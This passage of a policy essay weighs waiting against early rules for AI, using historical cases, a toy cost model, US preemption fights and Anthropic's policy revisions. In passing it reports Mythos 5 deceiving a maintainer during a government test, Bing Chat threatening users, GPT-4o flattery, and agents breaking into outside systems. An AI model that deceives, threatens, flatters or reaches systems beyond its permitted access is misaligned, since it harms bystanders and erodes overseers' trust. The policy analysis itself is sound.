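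A simpler cause of the long dispute is that Congress chose an end date in 2004 without saying what anyone had to learn by then. It did not ask for measures of readiness until 2015. The FAA produced a list in 2017, which included the size of the industry and its progress on voluntary standards, but set no targets. RAND concluded that nobody could use the list for a scientifically valid assessment. Each time the date approached, companies could argue that the industry was still young and the FAA could argue that it was mature, and there was no agreed test to show which was right.

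Waiting to regulate commercial human spaceflight appears to have done little harm so far. One person had died on such a flight by May 2025, and it is unclear whether a rule would have saved him. The harm could grow as companies fly more passengers, who know much less about rockets than test pilots do.

### The four histories side by side

| | Steam boilers | Criticality experiments | Recombinant DNA | Commercial spaceflight |
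|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known at the start | Useful tests by the 1830s; little about hidden cracks | The hazard and how to approach it safely | Very little about the real danger | Much from government flights; little about new vehicles |
| Who bore the risk | Workers, passengers and neighbours | Scientists and staff nearby | Laboratory workers, perhaps the public | Crews and passengers who had consented |
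| How people learned | Explosions, research and insurers' inspections | Experiments, overexposures and a death | Contained work and deliberate tests | Flights and one fatal accident |
| What led to formal rules | Two factory explosions in Massachusetts | A second death | A warning from scientists | For passenger safety, none yet; Congress has set a date |
| What delay cost or gained | Many deaths; a better code | At least one death; some speed during the war | No delay; early rules cost up to 2–3 years of research | One death, perhaps not preventable; freedom to try designs |

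The table makes early rules look like a small burden and waiting look deadly, which may partly be because people write more often about technologies that caused disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 technologies went without rules for their first twenty years and 10 of them caused a disaster. If historians wrote about 9 of those 10 but only 3 of the other 90, 75% of the 12 histories would involve a disaster, compared with 10% of all the technologies.

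Rules that came too early are also easy to overlook, because people rarely notice when an invention is delayed. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited steam vehicles on country roads to four miles an hour and required a person to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament did not raise the speed limit until 1896, and it is hard to say what British engineers would have built in the meantime without it.

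A selection of cases can also understate the harm from waiting if it includes only explosions and crashes, because it misses harm that appears slowly. Boilers and plutonium hurt people at a known moment, so the connection was obvious. Asbestos dust made people ill years after they breathed it. British factory inspectors described the harm in 1898, but the first British regulations did not come until 1931.

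All four cases are also American, and the United States could have acted sooner. Britain required official inquiries into boiler explosions from 1882, a generation before the Grover disaster. Researchers could learn more by comparing places that acted at different times than by adding another famous accident to the table. For example, American states adopted boiler rules in different years, so a historian could compare explosions per boiler in states that acted early and late, including states that had no famous accident.

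## When is a learning period before formal rules justified?

A learning period like the one Congress gave commercial spaceflight is justified only if people learn something by waiting, not merely because they are ignorant at the start. The better rule they write afterwards also has to prevent enough extra harm to make up for the years without a rule.

### The case for waiting

Early rules are based on poor knowledge. A legislator writing a law on chatbots in 2023 would probably have dealt with offensive and false answers, and would hardly have thought of agents leaving notes for one another on a package server. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gives the classic account of this problem. While a technology is new, people can still change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control is "costly and slow".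 *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) discusses this passage in its review of his work.

Politicians and researchers have made this argument about AI. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples to criticise them. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that nobody has past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from far more capable AI.

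Early rules are also hard to change. Companies design products and hire staff to comply with them, auditors build businesses on them, and officials fear being blamed if they loosen a rule and something goes wrong. The 1976 American guidelines on recombinant DNA had this problem. A poor early rule can therefore prevent a better one from being written a few years later.

Compliance can also take attention away from safety. If five safety engineers each spend two days a week on prescribed paperwork, their company loses the equivalent of two full-time engineers. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and Elizabeth Nichols described a more direct danger in *Nuclear Power Regulation*. They warned that in American nuclear plants, one safety system may interfere with another, so adding more of them often fails to make a plant safer.

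Wildavsky developed a general theory from such cases in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, in which a central authority tries to prevent errors, with resilience, in which many people try things, make small mistakes and recover. He mocked the demand for "trial without error", because people who forbid every risky trial give up benefits they will never hear about. As Short (1990) explains in the review essay *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can predict what will happen and know what to do about it. Otherwise, he thought, preventive measures may do more harm than good. Accidents did not change his mind. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days after the accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979) argued that accidents show that risk is part of life.

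Collingridge's dilemma supports acting early, before control becomes difficult, as much as it supports waiting, although people often cite him as another advocate of waiting. He advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct, and he called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". Genus and Stirling list several ways to keep this cost low, such as keeping alternatives open, avoiding large fixed costs and choosing technologies in which people find and fix errors quickly. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers has a low control cost because it can restore last week's version. The control cost is much higher if the company publishes the model's parameters, because it can never get all the copies back. Legislators can apply the same advice by writing rules that their successors can easily change.

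### The case against waiting

People can't learn by trial and error from a mistake that they don't survive, or that they notice only decades later. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) studied how the United States had regulated toxic chemicals, nuclear power and other environmental hazards. They accepted that trial and error is normally essential, since nobody can foresee every error in a complex decision. But some of these hazards could affect billions of people, some damage was irreversible, and evidence of harm could be slow to accumulate, taking about 25 years for the pesticide DDT and longer for asbestos.

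Morone and Woodhouse found that the United States had so far avoided the predicted catastrophes. They credited this partly to regulators' deliberate strategies, such as limiting the damage an error could do and testing for hazards instead of waiting for experience to reveal them. AI developers can likewise stage failures to learn about hazards without having to guess or wait for real harm.

In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that a society that believes the slightest error could spread into catastrophe would have to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. Wildavsky thought people held this belief far too readily. That may have been true of many chemicals, but whether the belief is justified depends on the particular hazard, so a general preference for resilience can't settle the question.

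The people harmed by the errors may also never have agreed to the trial. Short objects that Wildavsky adds up the benefits and harms for everyone and pays little attention to who gets which. Even Katzman, in a sympathetic review of *Searching for Safety*, notes that people find technologies least acceptable when many benefit and a few "hapless victims" are harmed. He suggests that compensation through the courts may make such risks more acceptable, although Wildavsky was very critical of American injury law. In 2026, outsiders bore much of the risk from tests of AI agents. For example, Mythos 5 tried to deceive a software maintainer who had not volunteered for the British government's test.

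People may also learn nothing while formal rules are delayed. Short points out that people discovered many hazards only because somebody, often a government, was monitoring for them. Casper and colleagues give an example from AI. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on how it arose, so other developers could learn little from it.

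Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with a system, and process rules govern how they do it, for instance by requiring them to document risks or report incidents. Poor knowledge can be a reason to postpone a ban on some use of AI, but it is a reason to require incident reports at once, because they supply the missing knowledge. The paper lists 15 such measures, including registration of the most capable models, protection for whistleblowers and independent risk assessments. By its count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one, a government institute for AI safety.

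The best reply to Casper and colleagues starts from what their opponents wrote, because the two sides agree on much more than the titles of their papers suggest. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors asked for strong evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy", and the same article called for incident reporting, monitoring and a registry. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but complain that the article gave regulators no particular role in these measures. They also object that five of its authors had undisclosed ties to companies, which is a reason to read the article with care but does not refute it.

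The remaining disagreement is about which rules are highly committal, and the reply has some force here. A company can register a model by filling in a form, but an independent risk assessment takes much longer and needs a standard for what counts as adequate, and that standard may be as immature as the science. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers had already promised to do the most burdensome items on their list, but this answer does not cover small companies that had made no such promises.

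A legislator can also require reports of unprecedented failures without knowing in advance how they will happen, by basing the duty on the limit that was broken. For example, a duty to report whenever an agent reaches a system that its operator had put off limits covers methods that nobody has thought of yet. So Casper and colleagues' argument holds for incident reports, but is weaker for the more demanding items on their list.

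### A small model of waiting

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how these arguments interact. One unit of harm is the amount a technology would do in a year without any rule. An early rule prevents a share *a* of that harm, and an informed rule, which people can write after *T* years of experience, prevents a larger share *b*. The calculation covers *H* years. Following the early rule imposes a burden equal to *c* units of harm a year, and the early rule has a probability *q* of permanently blocking the informed one.

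If legislators wait, they prevent nothing for *T* years and *b* a year after that:

waiting = b(H − T)

If they act early, they prevent *a* a year at a cost of *c* during the first *T* years. After that they either keep the early rule, with probability *q*, or replace it:

acting early = aT − cT + [qa + (1 − q)b](H − T)

Assuming that both rules cost the same to follow after year *T*, those later costs cancel out. Subtracting the second line from the first shows that waiting is better if

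q(b − a)(H − T) + cT > aT

The left side contains the expected loss from being stuck with the worse rule and the cost of following the early rule during the wait. The right side is the harm that the early rule would have prevented in that time. Suppose the early rule prevents 30% of the harm and the informed rule 70%, the wait lasts two years out of ten, and the early rule costs nothing. Waiting is then better if *q* is above 0.6 ÷ 3.2, or about 0.19. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different results.

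| Assumption | Waiting is better if *q* is above |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.19 |
| The early rule costs 0.1 units a year | 0.13 |
| The wait lasts five years instead of two | 0.75 |
| The early rule can delay the better one by two years at most | 0.75 |
| The early rule can delay the better one by one year at most | Never |
| The informed rule prevents 35% of the harm instead of 70% | Never |

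The case for waiting therefore depends heavily on how hard the early rule is to change. In this example, even if the early rule is certain to delay the better one, waiting can be the better choice only if that delay exceeds 18 months. Legislators who worry about locking in a bad rule can often solve the problem by making the rule easy to revise.

In the last row of the table, people learn almost nothing during the wait. This can happen because companies keep their failures secret, or because a failure destroys the evidence or leaves nobody able to study it. In either case *b* stays close to *a*, and the years without a rule bring no benefit.

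The model also treats harm as a steady yearly amount. That is reasonable for bad advice from chatbots, but not for a disaster that might happen once. A small yearly chance of an enormous loss can average the same yearly harm as many minor losses, but a society can recover from the minor ones and learn from them.

### Six conditions, and three kinds of AI

The arguments for and against waiting suggest six conditions that a regulator can examine one by one before agreeing to a learning period:

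- the harm stays within bounds, and people can undo it;
- people notice failures quickly;
- those at risk have consented, or somebody compensates them;
- somebody records the lessons and shares them;
- somebody has the authority and the means to stop the activity;
- the period ends on a fixed date, and legislators have said what they want to learn by then.

The last condition depends on legislators, not the technology. Whether the other five are met varies greatly between a chatbot's tone, an agent that can access external systems, and a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

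| Condition | Chatbot's tone | Agent with outside access | Dangerous biological capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, reversible harm | For most users | Often, but an agent can delete data or expose secrets | No |
| Quick detection | Yes, if users notice | Often not | Perhaps only after people fall ill |
| Consent or compensation | Partly, since users can leave | Rarely, since outsiders are at risk | No |
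| Recorded, shared lessons | Possible, and cheap | Possible, but often late | Only in part, since details could help attackers |
| Authority and means to stop | Yes, by restoring an older version | Only if monitoring works and staff act | Not after someone has the parameters or the instructions |

A learning period makes sense for most questions about tone. Nobody knows how warm a chatbot should be, and a law about it would probably have been bad. When an update made GPT-4o too flattering, OpenAI restored the earlier version within days and explained what had gone wrong. But a rare effect can hurt many people when 500 million use a product each week. If flattery led one user in 100,000 to do something seriously harmful, that would be 5,000 people, some of whom might not recover. The case for waiting is therefore weaker for children and people in a mental health crisis. For all users, it depends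 on developers publishing what they find.

Developers failed to meet several of the conditions in 2026 when their agents had access to outside systems. They took weeks or months to find some break-ins and warn the victims, who had not consented. Developers can meet the conditions much better inside a closed environment, where an agent can harm only fake companies. Leaving them free to experiment there is therefore reasonable, as is requiring some basic precautions before an agent can reach anyone else. These could include checking that a sandbox is really disconnected, giving someone on duty the power to stop a run, and warning victims promptly. Developers can take these precautions without understanding why agents attack, just as distance protected the experimenters at Los Alamos whatever went wrong.

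A model with dangerous biological capability meets almost none of the conditions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons, and another for models that could help expert teams make weapons capable of far more damage than COVID-19. Trial and error is the wrong approach here because people can't recover from the error, even though Wildavsky's general rule would favour it when it is uncertain how close any model is to causing such harm. People might not learn much from the error either, since investigators of an outbreak might never find out that an AI model had helped.

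Even here, strict rules can hinder vaccine researchers, who need some of the knowledge the rules restrict. Anthropic's safeguards reduce this problem by allowing exemptions for trusted users. Developers can also test their safeguards with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous knowledge, so they can learn whether the safeguards work without a real attack.

### Proposals to hold back American state laws

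In the United States, the argument about whether to delay AI rules has mostly concerned preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to bar states for ten years from enforcing most of their AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove this moratorium from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Its supporters tried again that November (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025), and several narrower measures followed.

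| Date | Measure | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Sets up a Justice Department task force to challenge them, and withholds some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones |
| 20 March 2026 | White House framework | Asks for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| June 2026 | Draft bill in the House | Would override laws on AI development for three years |
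| 1 July 2026 | Proposed Federal Trade Commission statement | Would treat them as overridden where they conflict with federal regulation |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Would bar new state duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |

None of these had become a federal statute by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. Commenting on the executive order, he argued that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

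The 2025 moratorium had a fixed end but did not specify what anyone should learn in those ten years. In the small model, with *H* extended to 20 years and the other numbers unchanged, a ten-year wait is worthwhile only if *q* is above 0.75. A three-year wait requires a *q* above only about 0.13, so the shorter period is much easier to defend. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the June draft together. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) adds that the draft would have extended an existing law on sharing cybersecurity information until 2035. That would preserve one channel for learning, though it covers attacks on computers better than misbehaviour by agents.

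Three years may still be too long. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also called the states "laboratories of democracy", since they can try different rules and show Congress how those rules work. This is a good argument for letting states go first, provided somebody compares the results, and a federal freeze would leave fewer rules to compare.

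Fiefia had proposed such a rule himself in HB 286, which would have required large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The bill passed a Utah House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate, after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Whatever its other faults, the law would have produced evidence. Opponents of early rules who say that legislators know too little should support reporting laws, and a freeze that also stops such laws undermines its own justification by keeping legislators from learning more.

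The industry's main argument, however, is for a consistent national approach. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, says companies otherwise have to follow many conflicting laws. States enacted 131 AI laws in 2025 by the association's count. It also estimates that overriding state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, though Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. A strict federal law would also provide a consistent national approach, so this argument doesn't justify having no rules.

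The FRONTIER Act differs from a plain freeze because it would replace state duties with federal ones. On 19 November, Trahan proposed a version that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her changes would also expand incident reporting, and that Obernolte had not agreed to them. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so her version has better prospects in 2027 than a plain freeze.

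AI laws have also proved less permanent than supporters of waiting fear. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, and the European Union has postponed its duties for high-risk systems. Two cases can't establish a value for *q*, but they suggest that it is lower for AI laws than the history of older rules might imply. Both changes gave companies lighter or later duties. When an early rule is easy to change, its supporters have to keep defending it against attempts to weaken it.

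### Between waiting and full rules

Governments can require reports before they restrict anything. In the small model, suppose a rule written after two years would prevent 50% of the harm without reports and 70% with them. Over the remaining eight years, the better rule would prevent an additional 0.2 × 8, or 1.6 years' worth of harm. Reporting would be justified even if it imposed a burden of 0.15 units in every one of the ten years and prevented nothing directly. The advantage disappears if nobody reads the reports, or if the officials who do can't share the lessons with other developers.

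The EU's AI Act lets companies try something new under a regulator's supervision, in trials called "regulatory sandboxes". The authorities agree a plan with the company and can suspend the trial. A company that follows the plan in good faith does not face fines under the Act, but it remains liable for damage to other people. Such a trial can therefore meet most of the six conditions. It works well for a medical chatbot with 200 volunteers, but much less well for an agent that might act outside the trial and affect people who never volunteered. The results may also look better than they would in ordinary use, because companies choose what to enter and know that the regulator is watching.

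Legislators can also write rules that expire. This limits how long a bad rule can block a better one, but it can also remove a good rule. Congress set the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which the June draft would have extended, to expire after ten years. It lapsed for some weeks in autumn 2025, while Congress was deadlocked over the budget, and companies that shared warnings temporarily lost its legal protection. Expiry is a sensible default for rules on matters such as a chatbot's tone. A rule against irreversible harm should stay in force until somebody shows that it is unnecessary, with a fixed date for reviewing the evidence.

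The remaining option is a conditional commitment, in which a developer or a government decides in advance what it will do if a model reaches a certain ability. This doesn't require predicting when that will happen, and the commitment imposes little burden until then. But it works only if someone can tell when the condition is met and the commitment is still in force at that point.

### When is a revision learning, and when is it retreat?

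Anthropic published the first conditional commitments of this kind in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union drew on them for their laws. This is some of the best evidence for a learning period in AI, because companies tried the idea voluntarily before legislators wrote laws based on it. It does not prove that the frameworks made models safer.

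Anthropic has also revised its policy repeatedly. After the first year it admitted several lapses, which are still listed on its page about the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company learned from this and tightened its practice by starting to track such gaps. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six. Anthropic argued that rushing makes tests worse, which is plausible, but a three-day delay is weak evidence for doubling the interval.

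The rewrite of 24 February 2026 went much further. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if others do not. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development and the world might become less safe. It also stated that this situation "has not yet arisen".

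Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. GovAI concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it will not keep, and that the effect of the change would depend on how Anthropic and its competitors behaved afterwards.

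Honesty is valuable, but it doesn't show whether a revision reflects learning. To judge that, readers can ask what new evidence prompted the change, whether the old commitment was about to become burdensome, and whether outsiders can check what replaced it.

On 10 February, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that its judgements were more subjective than it would like. The new policy therefore calls for a reasoned case that a model is safe and relies less on fixed safety levels. But Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise because of a prediction about competitors. It had discovered nothing about its models that showed the promised safeguards were unnecessary.

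The timing also looks bad. Anthropic rewrote the policy just 14 days after the report of 10 February. Under the old policy, a model that crossed that threshold would have triggered further requirements. Anthropic had judged that its latest model did not cross it, so the company was not escaping a duty that already applied, but it loosened the commitment just as it was becoming harder to tell whether the commitment applied.

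In some respects, outsiders can check the replacement better than the old promise. Anthropic now has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and some of these reports will go to outside reviewers. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals. The goals are "not hard commitments", but the company says it will try not to lower one just because it missed it. It keeps the old roadmaps online, so anyone can check whether it has lowered any goals. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews. By July the policy was at version 3.4.

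The new reports and the more flexible tests look like learning, while ending the unconditional promise was a retreat, though Anthropic explained it openly. A company can weaken its written commitments and still act with care. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit, and it paused some of its training that summer. But the policy did not require that pause, and Anthropic could decide differently next time.

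Anthropic's reason for the retreat is also an argument against relying on voluntary policies for much longer. If no developer can keep a promise that puts it at a disadvantage to rivals that made none, more years of experience will not produce a promise that developers will keep. Anthropic wrote that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers, possibly through national regulation. A legislature, unlike a company, can impose the same condition on every developer in its jurisdiction.
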